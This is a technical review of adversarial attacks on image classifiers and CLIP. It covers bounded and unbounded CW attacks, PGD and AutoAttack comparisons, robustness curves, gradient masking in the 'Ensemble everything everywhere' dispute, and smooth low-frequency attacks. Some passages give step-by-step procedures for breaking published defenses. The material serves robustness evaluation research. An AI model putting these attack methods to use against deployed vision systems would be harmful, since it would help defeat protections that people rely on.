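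Fares and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on the whole detector, using a vision-language model, UniDiffuser. The attack used 100 steps of PGD under an L∞ limit of 8/255, averaged over the detector's random choices. It replaced the step where the model writes out words with a small network that gradients can pass through. Detection exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders. However, the test used only ten pairs of images and targets, and this attack also limited the size of the perturbation.

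### The bounded form on CLIP

In the recent work on CLIP, the CW attack is usually PGD with a different loss. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, say so outright. To fit the attack to an L∞ limit, they optimize its objective inside PGD with a fixed step size and project the perturbation back into the limit after every step. With the margin loss for an attacker who will accept any wrong class, the update is:

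xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ [maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ(xₙ) − Z_y(xₙ)]) )

This version drops the distance term, so it no longer needs the constant c or the search over c. The loss does not penalize larger perturbations as long as they stay within the limit.

Xing and colleagues also put an L∞ limit on all their attacks, including a ten-step CW attack at 1/255. TGA-ZSR is a fine-tuning method that trains CLIP to keep attending to the same parts of a picture when someone alters it. The CW results published with it also use a limit of 1/255.

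For a model with only two classes, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin makes almost no difference, because both losses push the image in the same direction. Write pᵢ for the probability of class i. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then:

∇L = Σᵢ≠y pᵢ · ∇(Zᵢ − Z_y)

With only one wrong class, the sum has a single term, the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by a positive number. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so that number has no effect and the two attacks take identical steps. They can differ when the probabilities are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which disabled older attacks on defensive distillation. They can also differ when several wrong classes are plausible, because cross-entropy then pushes the input toward a weighted mixture of them, while the margin loss pushes it toward the closest one.

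Rounding is unlikely to matter much for undefended CLIP. Cui and colleagues report that, on clean images, the best prompt's cosine similarity averages 0.292 and the mean over all prompts is 0.217. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so a prompt with average similarity has a logit about 7.5 below the best prompt's. It therefore gets roughly 1/2,000 of the best prompt's probability, which is far too large to round to zero.

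The second situation occurs with PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with two classes, tumor and no tumor. In both Cui's and Xing's results, switching from PGD to bounded CW changes the accuracy of the adversarially fine-tuned models on PCAM by at most 0.34 percentage points. The differences can be much larger on datasets with many classes.

### Changing the loss and changing the limit

Xing and colleagues' results allow a comparison between changing the attack's loss and changing its perturbation limit. Their figures are averages over 16 datasets, and the fine-tuned models were trained at a limit of 1/255. TTC (test-time counterattack) is their own defense, which they tested here with attacks that did not take it into account.

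| Model | PGD, 1/255 | Bounded CW, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 2.70% | 3.54% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 26.54% | 26.09% | 6.51% |
| PMG-AFT | 28.76% | 27.62% | 7.03% |
| FARE | 20.00% | 20.86% | 1.50% |
| TTC | 39.17% | 38.17% | 20.63% |

Changing the loss shifted each average by at most 1.2 points, and it made the attack slightly weaker against FARE and undefended CLIP. Raising the limit to 4/255 lowered the average for each of the four defenses by at least 18 points. TTC's average would probably have fallen further under identical settings, since Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps for it at the higher limit instead of two.

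A second row of similar results labeled "CW" is therefore weak confirmation of the PGD results. Both attacks start near the same image, search the same region with the same number of steps, and follow gradients that mostly agree. If PGD missed adversarial images because ten steps were too few, for example, bounded CW probably missed them too.

### AGFT and its fifteen attacks

The change of loss did matter for AGFT, Cui and colleagues' own defense. TeCoA trains the encoder on the true class alone, while AGFT uses the probabilities that the original CLIP gives to all the prompts for the clean image, so the encoder also learns which wrong classes are close to the right one. Before training, AGFT flattens these probabilities by multiplying the logits by 0.4. Cui and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and tested on 15 datasets, including ImageNet.

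Under 20-step PGD at 1/255, AGFT kept 46.6% accuracy. The next best method was GLADIATOR, which makes the features more varied and adds noise to them during training. Its accuracy was 43.5%, which Cui and colleagues took from the original GLADIATOR paper. Under bounded CW, AGFT had 43.1% and GLADIATOR 42.5%. AGFT's accuracy was 3.5 points lower than under PGD, while the other fine-tuned models dropped by 0.6 to 1.1 points, so AGFT's lead over GLADIATOR shrank from 3.1 points to 0.6.

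The flattened training targets are a plausible explanation, though Cui and colleagues do not discuss it. AGFT's average confidence in its answer on clean images is 24%, compared with 54% to 60% for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. When the remaining probability is spread over many wrong classes, the cross-entropy gradient points toward a mix of them, so PGD uses part of its small permitted perturbation on classes that will never become the top prediction. The margin loss avoids this. AGFT's drops on individual datasets are consistent with this explanation: 0.3 points on PCAM (two classes), 2.1 on CIFAR-10 (ten), 5.1 on ImageNet (1,000) and 6.0 on Stanford Cars (196). The number of classes cannot fully explain the drops, since ImageNet has five times as many classes as Stanford Cars but a smaller drop.

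Cui and colleagues also ran a longer list of attacks at the same limit. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with accuracy on clean images for comparison.

| Attack | AGFT | TGA-ZSR | PMG-AFT | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 61.4 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD | 46.6 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 38.5 |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 46.6 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 38.5 |
| DI²-FGSM (randomly resizes the image) | 49.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 41.9 |
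| TI-FGSM (blurs the gradient) | 53.3 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| NI-FGSM (momentum with a look ahead) | 55.7 | 48.9 | 52.1 | 49.5 |
| PI-FGSM (spreads changes over patches) | 46.7 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| PI-FGSM++ (a later version) | 47.9 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Bounded CW | 43.1 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| AutoAttack (two parts) | 42.8 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| PGD, random target | 58.0 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
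| PGD, least likely target | 58.4 | 52.9 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| MI-FGSM, random target | 58.0 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| DI²-FGSM, random target | 58.9 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| TI-FGSM, random target | 59.9 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 54.6 |
| NI-FGSM, random target | 60.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 55.2 |

Cui and colleagues average the 15 attacks and get 52.3% for AGFT, 3.6 points above the best of the three other methods compared here. But an attacker would use whichever attack works best, and AutoAttack leaves AGFT almost ten points below that average. The six targeted attacks barely lower AGFT's score, which is 61.4% with no attack and between 58.0% and 60.4% under them. Several of the other attacks, including TI-FGSM, are designed mainly to make images that transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect, and with full access to the model they do worse than plain PGD. Only bounded CW and AutoAttack are appreciably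 stronger than PGD.

Cui and colleagues ran only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and left out Square Attack and FAB. So no attack on the list minimizes distance, even though the list includes "CW" and "AutoAttack".

### Why the same model gets different scores

People often justify running AutoAttack on CLIP by citing PMG-AFT's original evaluation, where undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under ten-step PGD and only 1.74% under AutoAttack. Other researchers' results at the same perturbation limit of 1/255 suggest a narrower conclusion than the large failure of PGD that this gap appears to show. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under PGD and then, where available, under AutoAttack.

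| Evaluation | PGD steps | Fine-tuned on | Undefended CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT's original | 10 | TinyImageNet | 17.38 / 1.74 | 26.96 / 10.33 | 31.95 / 17.91 |
| TGA-ZSR's original | 100 | TinyImageNet | 4.90 / 0.09 | 28.06 / 26.55 | 32.51 / 30.78 |
| Xing and colleagues | 10 | TinyImageNet | 2.70 / – | 26.54 / – | 28.76 / – |
| Cui and colleagues | 20 | ImageNet | 6.24 / – | 38.51 / 37.01 | 41.66 / 40.09 |

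Some of the differences have simple causes. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is much larger than TinyImageNet, and chose a new learning rate for PMG-AFT because the original suited the smaller dataset. The averages also cover slightly different datasets. Xing and colleagues left TinyImageNet out of theirs and held back a tenth of its training images for evaluation. They add that how images are prepared for CLIP significantly affects fine-tuned models' results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain small images.

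Fine-tuning choices can't explain the differences in the column for undefended CLIP, which wasn't fine-tuned. The number of steps can't explain them either, because Xing and colleagues' attack did more damage in 10 steps than the attack in TGA-ZSR's evaluation did in 100. In PMG-AFT's original evaluation, PGD lowered CLIP's accuracy on PCAM only from 53.4% to 51.6%, while Xing and colleagues' PGD lowered it to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the two PGD attacks left accuracies of 42.2% and 0.7%. Small samples may have added noise. PMG-AFT's evaluation reports accuracies of 0.39%, 3.13% and 3.91% on an aircraft dataset, which match 1/256, 8/256 and 10/256, and this suggests that it used only 256 of the dataset's images. But a sample of that size would typically put an accuracy off by about three points, which is too little to explain gaps of more than 40 points.

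Most of the gap between 17.38% and 1.74% therefore comes from an unusually weak, poorly tuned run of PGD. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA keeps 10.33% in one evaluation and 26.55% in another, with the same training dataset and the same ε. AutoAttack has no step size to tune, so the difference probably lies in the trained models, the images or how the evaluators prepared them. Comparing a defense's score in one paper with a rival's in another is unreliable even when both papers name the same attack and use the same ε.

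### What bounding the attack buys

Cui and colleagues reasonably bound the CW attack to fit the L∞ limit they use throughout. Robust accuracy only makes sense at a stated limit, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture can defeat any classifier. A common limit also lets them put 15 attacks in one table, and it matches what the defenses were trained for. Compute is another reason, since the original search could take 200,000 steps for one image, while PGD here takes 20.

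Cui and colleagues also tested the models fine-tuned at 1/255 with PGD at four limits, which gives some information about distance.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.9% | 38.5% | 22.3% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.2% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.1% | 40.8% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 10.3% |
| AGFT | 61.4% | 46.6% | 29.8% | 16.6% | 8.9% |

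Linear interpolation between the tested limits gives an estimate of the median distance at which each model fails on images it classifies correctly when clean: about 1.6/255 for TeCoA, 1.7/255 for PMG-AFT, and 1.9/255 for both TGA-ZSR and AGFT. For AGFT, half of those images is 30.7% of the total, and its accuracy falls to that level just below 2/255. AGFT leads TGA-ZSR by almost six points at 1/255, but its median is no higher because much of that lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. At 4/255 TGA-ZSR is ahead. These medians are upper bounds, and AGFT's is probably the loosest, since PGD with cross-entropy overstated its accuracy at 1/255 more than the other models'.

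The estimates are coarse because they pool 15 quite different datasets and don't describe individual images. They also apply only to L∞ distance, and Cui and colleagues leave L2 perturbations to future work.

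## What can an attack with no distance limit show?

Cui and colleagues ran PGD at four limits, which gives four points on a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. The unconstrained CW attack gives the whole curve in one run. Researchers also use unconstrained attacks to check that an evaluation works at all, and to represent attackers who don't care what the altered picture looks like.

### From distances to a curve

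Suppose the attack returns L2 distances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 2.4 and 5.0 for five images. If the attacker may change an image by at most 1.0, only the first two adversarial images are within reach, so the model's robust accuracy is 60%. At a limit of 2.0 it is 40%, and at 5.0 it is zero. Nobody has to run the attack again for a new limit, because it is enough to count the distances above it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve this way, with N test images and d(x) for the distance the attack found for image x:

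ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero. If the attack fails on an image, that image counts as correct at every limit.

The table compares this model with a second one, whose five distances are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.

| L2 limit | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
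| 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 40% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 0% |

The two models would appear equally robust if tested only at a distance limit of 1.0. The second model has a larger median distance than the first (1.2 against 1.1) but a smaller mean (0.90 against 1.92). The mean distance equals the area under the curve because each image adds a strip as long as its distance.

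The accuracy curves of real models also cross. Scionis and colleagues attacked 30 published image classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. At the standard CIFAR-10 L2 limit of 0.5, a classifier trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. The order reverses at larger limits. They score each model by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area it would get if it matched the best distance in the comparison on every image. The second classifier scores slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. When they ranked the CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at a range of L2 limits, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places.

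The measured distances are upper bounds, so a stronger search can only lower the curve. For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance found by any of several attacks, including DDN and FMN but not the CW attack. On one ImageNet model, this lowered accuracy at an L2 limit of 3.0 from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. They also suggest saving computing time by judging a new defense worse than an established one if a quick evaluation puts its curve lower, because further attacks can't raise it. Further attacks could still lower the established defense's curve, so the shortcut depends on how thoroughly that defense was tested.

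### L2 and L∞ limits on the same image

A run that minimizes L2 distance gives only an L2 curve, while nearly all published figures for CLIP use L∞ limits. One can partly convert between the two. If each of n color values changes by at most ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most ε√n. For a 224-by-224 color image, √n is about 388, so an L∞ limit of 1/255 allows an L2 distance of up to about 1.52, and a limit of 4/255 allows up to about 6.09.

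ImageNet benchmarks commonly use an L2 limit of 3.0 and an L∞ limit of 4/255. Models often do worse under the L2 limit, even though it is about half as large by the conversion. One model in Scionis and colleagues' comparison, trained against L∞ attacks, kept 45.3% accuracy at the L∞ limit but only 4.8% at the L2 limit. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change where it does the most damage, and training against L∞ attacks doesn't make a model robust to such concentrated changes.

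The conversion also gives a check on an L2 attack. If PGD fools a model on an image within 1/255, then an adversarial image exists at an L2 distance of 1.52 or less, and a CW attack that returns 2.0 for the same image has failed to find it. In Xing and colleagues' results, undefended CLIP kept 2.7% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, so a well-run CW attack on the same images should return at most 1.52 for more than 97% of them. Cui and colleagues' PGD left TeCoA with 6.8% accuracy at 4/255, so the nearest adversarial image is at an L2 distance of 6.09 or less for at least 93% of their images. A small L2 distance doesn't show that PGD would succeed at 1/255, because an adversarial image at an L2 distance of 1.0 may change a few values by far more than 1/255.

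### When an attack with no limit fails

Without a distance limit, the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with a photograph of a cat, so every test image has an adversarial version, provided the model can recognize cats at all. If accuracy levels off above zero as the allowed distance grows, the attack's search has failed. An unlimited attack should always succeed 100% of the time, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting its distance instead of its success rate.

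The same reasoning applies to the 4.2% of images on which Chen and colleagues could not make the model produce the full target caption. Every target was a caption that the model had written for some other picture, so replacing the image with that other picture would have produced it. The attack failed on those images because its search missed a change that existed, not because the captioner resisted it.

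Some robustness results are impossible even when the attack has a distance limit. An L∞ limit of 0.5, half the full pixel range, lets an attacker turn any picture solid gray. The model has to give all these identical pictures the same answer, so its accuracy can't beat random guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Carlini and colleagues point out that no defense can make the median distance needed to fool a model larger than that.

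A plateau may come from the attack's code or from the defense. Cinà and colleagues found that L∞ versions of the CW attack in two software libraries succeeded on only 86.2% of images on average across five CIFAR-10 models, even with no limit on distance, while PGD reached 100%. The study's cap of 2,000 passes through the model may explain part of the shortfall. A CW attack can also stall because its search never tries a large enough c, as in the linear example, where any c below 1.5 fails. Running the same code on an undefended model helps separate the causes. If the attack reaches 100% there but stalls on the defended model, gradient masking is the likely explanation.

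*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defense can spoil gradients. It can include an operation with no useful derivative or one that runs into rounding errors, as defensive distillation did. It can add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it can chain so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The paper gives five warning signs:

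- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no size limit does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

In each case, a weaker attacker does at least as well as a stronger one, or an attacker with unlimited freedom still fails. Neither can happen if the stronger attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues advise making these comparisons image by image, because a gradient attack can do better on average and still fail on images where a cruder attack succeeds. For a defense that uses randomness, they suggest fixing the random draw. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

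Gradient masking was common when the paper appeared. Of nine defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, seven depended on it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the other two defenses, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255. Their paper had already included all five checks.

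### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

A defense can pass the unlimited test and still have masked gradients at small distances. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes an image classifier that processes four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and color changes. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.

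The classifier combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gives that class and takes the third-highest of the resulting scores. No single layer can dominate the result, and the layer that decides the outcome can change as the attacker alters the image.

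Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best published figures were 74% and 43%. With some adversarial training, these figures rose to about 78% and 51% for their method. They thought it very unlikely that the method was accidentally masking gradients.

Attacks with large limits seemed to support the defense's robustness claims. Starting from a plain gray picture and following the gradient toward a class produced pictures that people could recognize as that class. With changes of up to 128/255, the attack turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that these results were persuasive because they suggested that the defense left gradients usable and that the model relied on the same visual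 features as people, which other researchers had seen in models that really were robust.

Zhang and colleagues then plotted the model's loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Averaging over many random draws made the large-scale shape much more regular, but small spikes remained. This would explain how the defense could pass one test and fail another. A search allowed to travel far can follow the overall slope, while one confined to 8/255 gets stuck among the spikes.

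A second test supported the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial image nearby, and the original evaluation's attack found only 60% of them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results had also suggested a problem. AutoAttack's two stages had reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 37%, but the headline figure was 48%, apparently because many images that had fooled the model once no longer did so when it drew new noise.

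Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its published code and measured 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. Their own attack used only known techniques:

1. Run PGD for 500 steps on a copy of the model that replaces CrossMax with a plain average.
2. Average the gradient over many random draws at each step.
3. Show the resulting images to the full defense, and continue with a few more PGD steps on it where they fail.
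4. Restart the last stage several times, and test the images that succeed with fresh randomness.

Even without the first trick, 500 steps of PGD on the full defense reduced accuracy to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100, lower than AutoAttack had. The first version of the paper reported final accuracies of 4% and 1%, respectively.

Those last two figures were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced them to a bug in the attack. Each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so a perturbation could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. That is more than enough to turn any picture gray, so near-zero accuracy at that size doesn't measure the defense's robustness. Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake.

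With the error fixed, the attack lowers accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would score 10% and 1%, so the defense keeps some robustness on CIFAR-100 and almost none on CIFAR-10. Fort reports that a stronger version of the model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test, under an adaptive attack that respected the limit. That is still far below 48%, unless the true figure is much higher than 20%. The corrected results still support the case for masking, and the recognizable pictures were poor evidence of robustness at 8/255.

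### Has the picture really changed?

An attacker who uploads their own image to a chatbot has no reason to keep it recognizable, because it doesn't have to look innocent to anyone else. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware, which can be altered by any amount as long as it still works and evades detection. Researchers have also used image perturbations of unlimited size to test the safety training of vision-language models.

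The main objection to attacks with no distance limit is that a large enough change alters what the picture shows. If an attack turns a pear into an apple, a model that answers "apple" is right. This is a serious problem for classification, where the correct answer depends on the picture. It matters less when testing whether a model ever produces output that it should refuse whatever the picture shows.

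Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limits the defense claimed to withstand. A successful CW attack at an L2 distance of 10 may show that a defense is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to L∞ changes of 1/255.

Reporting the distance answers much of the objection that an unconstrained attack may turn one object into another. The change of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed on Inception v3 is too small to do that, so the objection matters only at large distances. Researchers can also choose a threshold afterwards and count any adversarial image beyond it as a failed attack, as long as they state the threshold.

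When an attack makes visible changes, an ordinary alteration of the same size can serve as a control. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, put 64-by-64-pixel patches on photographs without limiting how much the pixels inside them could change. A patch optimized to make CLIP output "cake" succeeded on 81% of images. A sticker of an ordinary cake succeeded on 18%, but in those cases the output was partly justified because the photograph now contained a cake. The 63-point gap is therefore a better estimate of CLIP's error than the 81%.

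The comparison also depends on what counts as success. "Cake" was among CLIP's five highest-ranked answers for 91% of images with the optimized patch and 75% with the ordinary sticker, so the sticker produced most of that effect without an attack. The optimized patch was much less effective on another model, SigLIP, making "cake" the top answer for 21% of images, compared with 15% for the sticker. A border only four pixels wide made CLIP answer "cake" for 92% of images. That error is harder to excuse because a border leaves the main subject in plain view.

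A perceptual distance is meant to measure how different two pictures look. The best-known example, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both pictures through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the features at several layers, weighting the differences to match people's judgments about which pictures look alike. An attack can minimize LPIPS instead of L2 distance, or a researcher can use LPIPS to discard adversarial images that have changed too much. But the network LPIPS relies on may itself be vulnerable to adversarial images, so an attack that minimizes LPIPS could find a picture that looks different from the original to people even though the LPIPS distance is small.

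The most direct method is to ask people what the altered picture shows. Fort did this informally in November 2024 with a lecture audience at EPFL in Switzerland. The audience saw two CIFAR-100 images that an attack had altered by no more than 8/255, and a short list of possible classes. Most made the same mistakes as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Fort argues that some attacks within the standard limit therefore change what a picture shows, and that benchmarks shouldn't count every attack within that limit as an error.

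Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the short list of classes may have influenced the audience. A proper study would use randomly chosen adversarial images, include unaltered ones for comparison, and let people name what they saw. The concern is weaker for CLIP at the usual perturbation limits, because Schlarmann and colleagues judged changes of 2/255 imperceptible and CLIP's larger images show people much more detail.

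### Is a small distance a small change?

Critics of norm limits make the opposite objection, that L2 and L∞ distances poorly measure what people notice. Brightening every color value in a 224-by-224 picture by 10/255 gives an L2 distance of 15.2 and an L∞ distance ten times the usual limit of 1/255, but few people would notice without the original beside it. Turning a 9-by-9-pixel square from black to white gives almost the same L2 distance, 15.6, and leaves an obvious white spot. Shifting a picture with sharp edges sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, although the picture looks the same.

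Carlini and colleagues still defend norm limits as a minimum standard, because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. They also recommend testing general-purpose defenses with rotations, shifts and common image corruptions.

The CW attack still has this problem without a size limit because it minimizes L2 distance. If both the slight brightening and a scattered pattern with an L2 distance of 1 would fool a model, the attack will favor the scattered pattern and leave the model's weakness to brightening untested.

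## Why do smooth perturbations get past defenses that stop ordinary ones?

An attacker has to make the search favor smooth perturbations to test whether a model is weak to changes that vary gradually across an image, such as brightening. Several groups did this in 2018 and 2019, mostly on plain image classifiers, and their images got past defenses that stopped ordinary attacks. The usual explanation is that those defenses removed fine-grained noise but left gradual changes intact.

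### What an averaging filter removes

Spatial frequency measures how quickly a pattern alternates from pixel to pixel. A checkerboard perturbation, which alternates between +1 and −1 along every row and column, has the highest frequency possible in an image. A uniform shift of +1 has a frequency of zero.

A 3×3 averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its eight neighbors. Around a +1 on the checkerboard, the four diagonal neighbors are also +1 and the other four are −1. The nine values add up to 1, so the filter returns 1/9. On the uniform shift, it averages nine ones and returns 1.

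Most patterns lie between these extremes. If vertical stripes follow a cosine wave that repeats every p pixels, the filter multiplies their strength by (1 + 2 cos(2π/p)) / 3.

| Stripes repeat every | Strength left after the filter |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 33%, with light and dark swapped |
| 3 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 33% |
| 8 pixels | 80% |
| 16 pixels | 95% |
| 32 pixels | 99% |

A filter wide enough to remove a smooth perturbation would also remove much of the picture, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Guessing Smart* that most of the winning defenses in a 2017 NeurIPS competition relied on denoising, median filters or random transformations, which mainly disrupt fine-grained noise.

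### Keeping only the low frequencies

The most direct way to make a perturbation smooth is to delete its high frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, did this with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a perturbation as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For an image d pixels wide and d pixels high, the transform gives a d-by-d table of weights, with finer patterns further down and to the right. A mask m keeps the first n rows and columns and sets everything else to zero, and the inverse transform turns the result back into pixels:

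FreqMask(δ) = IDCT( m ⊙ DCT(δ) )

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attack adds FreqMask(δ) to the image and follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so it searches only among smooth perturbations. For a 299-pixel image and n = 128, the mask keeps 18.3% of the weights, and the finest remaining pattern repeats about every 4.7 pixels. With n = 32, it keeps 1.1%, and the finest pattern repeats about every 19 pixels.

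Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. They attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained one with each of the competition's four best preprocessing defenses placed in front of it: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and a median filter. They used PGD with momentum, under an L∞ limit of 16/255 when any wrong class counted as success and 32/255 when the attack had to produce a chosen class.

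The low-frequency attack fooled the classifier as often with the competition-winning trained denoiser as without it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended ImageNet models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. They also tried masks that kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. These did worse, so the low-frequency attack's advantage didn't come merely from searching over fewer values.

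On the adversarially trained classifier, the mask helped only when the attack had a single step or had to reach a chosen target. When the attack had ten steps and could aim for any wrong class, the ordinary version did at least as well. Low-frequency adversarial images were easier to find on this model, but they weren't the only ones. The attack on the four preprocessors was computed without taking the defense into account, and an ordinary attack optimized through the denoiser might also have worked. The classifier was also trained on perturbations from single-step attacks, which is weak adversarial training by later standards.

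On CIFAR-10, the result was the opposite. Sharma and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, and its error rate fell steadily as they removed frequencies, from 54.6% with no mask to 26.5% with n = 4. Its error rate without any attack is 12.9%. They suggest that 32-pixel images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. But this model had also had stronger adversarial training than the ImageNet one, and we can't tell from this experiment whether image size or training explains the result.

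### SmoothFool's blurred steps

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, wanted the smallest perturbation that is also smooth. They define the roughness of a perturbation r as the energy of whatever a blur h removes from it:

Ω(r) = ‖r − r ∗ h‖₂²

The symbol ∗ stands for applying the filter. A uniform shift has zero roughness. If h is the 3×3 averaging filter, it removes 8/9 of the checkerboard's amplitude, so 64/81 (79%) of the checkerboard's energy counts as rough.

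The attack builds on DeepFool and works in rounds:

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby adversarial image xₚ.
2. Compute w, the gradient at xₚ of the new class's score minus the original class's score. This direction is perpendicular to the decision boundary.
3. Blur w with a Gaussian filter g to get a smooth direction w̃.
4. Treat the boundary as flat and move along w̃ until reaching it.
5. Bring stray pixel values back into the valid range, blurring the correction as well, because clipping each pixel separately would leave sharp edges in the perturbation.
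6. Start again from the new image if the model still gives the original class.

The fourth step is:

r = [ w · (xₚ − x) / (w · w̃) ] w̃

Smoothness makes the perturbation longer. Suppose w has a smooth part of length 1 and a rough part of length 3, at right angles to each other, and the blur removes the rough part completely. If w · r has to reach 10 to cross the boundary, the shortest perturbation has a length of 10/√10, or about 3.2, while the shortest smooth one has a length of 10.

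On ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels raised the average L2 distance from DeepFool's 0.28 to 0.55. The share of the perturbation's energy in its rough part fell from 83% to 4%. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the same blur raised the distance much more, from 0.21 to 1.60. Even with a blur of about 33 pixels, as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, the attack fooled the classifier on half the images. At that width, the attack does little more than add one constant to each color channel.

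Dabouei and colleagues then made adversarial images against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and tested them on defended versions. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each defense and SmoothFool's blur width in pixels.

| Defense | Iterated fast gradient sign | DeepFool | SmoothFool, 1 | SmoothFool, 3 | SmoothFool, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on single-step attacks | 32.6 | 15.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
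| Training on PGD | 21.0 | 12.3 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Training on attacks from several models | 18.7 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| Training on SmoothFool, width 1 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| Trained denoiser | 9.3 | 11.2 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| MagNet (maps inputs toward ordinary pictures) | 10.7 | 8.9 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 |

Dabouei and colleagues attribute the rising figures to smoothness, but the perturbations also get larger as the blur widens. DeepFool moves images only a small fraction as far from the originals as SmoothFool does. Its images barely cross the undefended model's decision boundary, so any defense that moves the boundary slightly will stop them. A fair test would compare smooth and rough perturbations of equal size. When Sharma and colleagues held the size limit fixed on CIFAR-10, smoothness only weakened the attack. Size may therefore explain a good part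 of SmoothFool's success.

The results of training on SmoothFool images are more informative about frequency. That training cut the success rate of equally smooth attacks to 11.5%, but more than half of the smoothest attacks still worked. DeepFool succeeded 37.2% of the time, three times its rate against the PGD-trained model. SmoothFool training made the model robust mainly to the kind of perturbation it had trained on.

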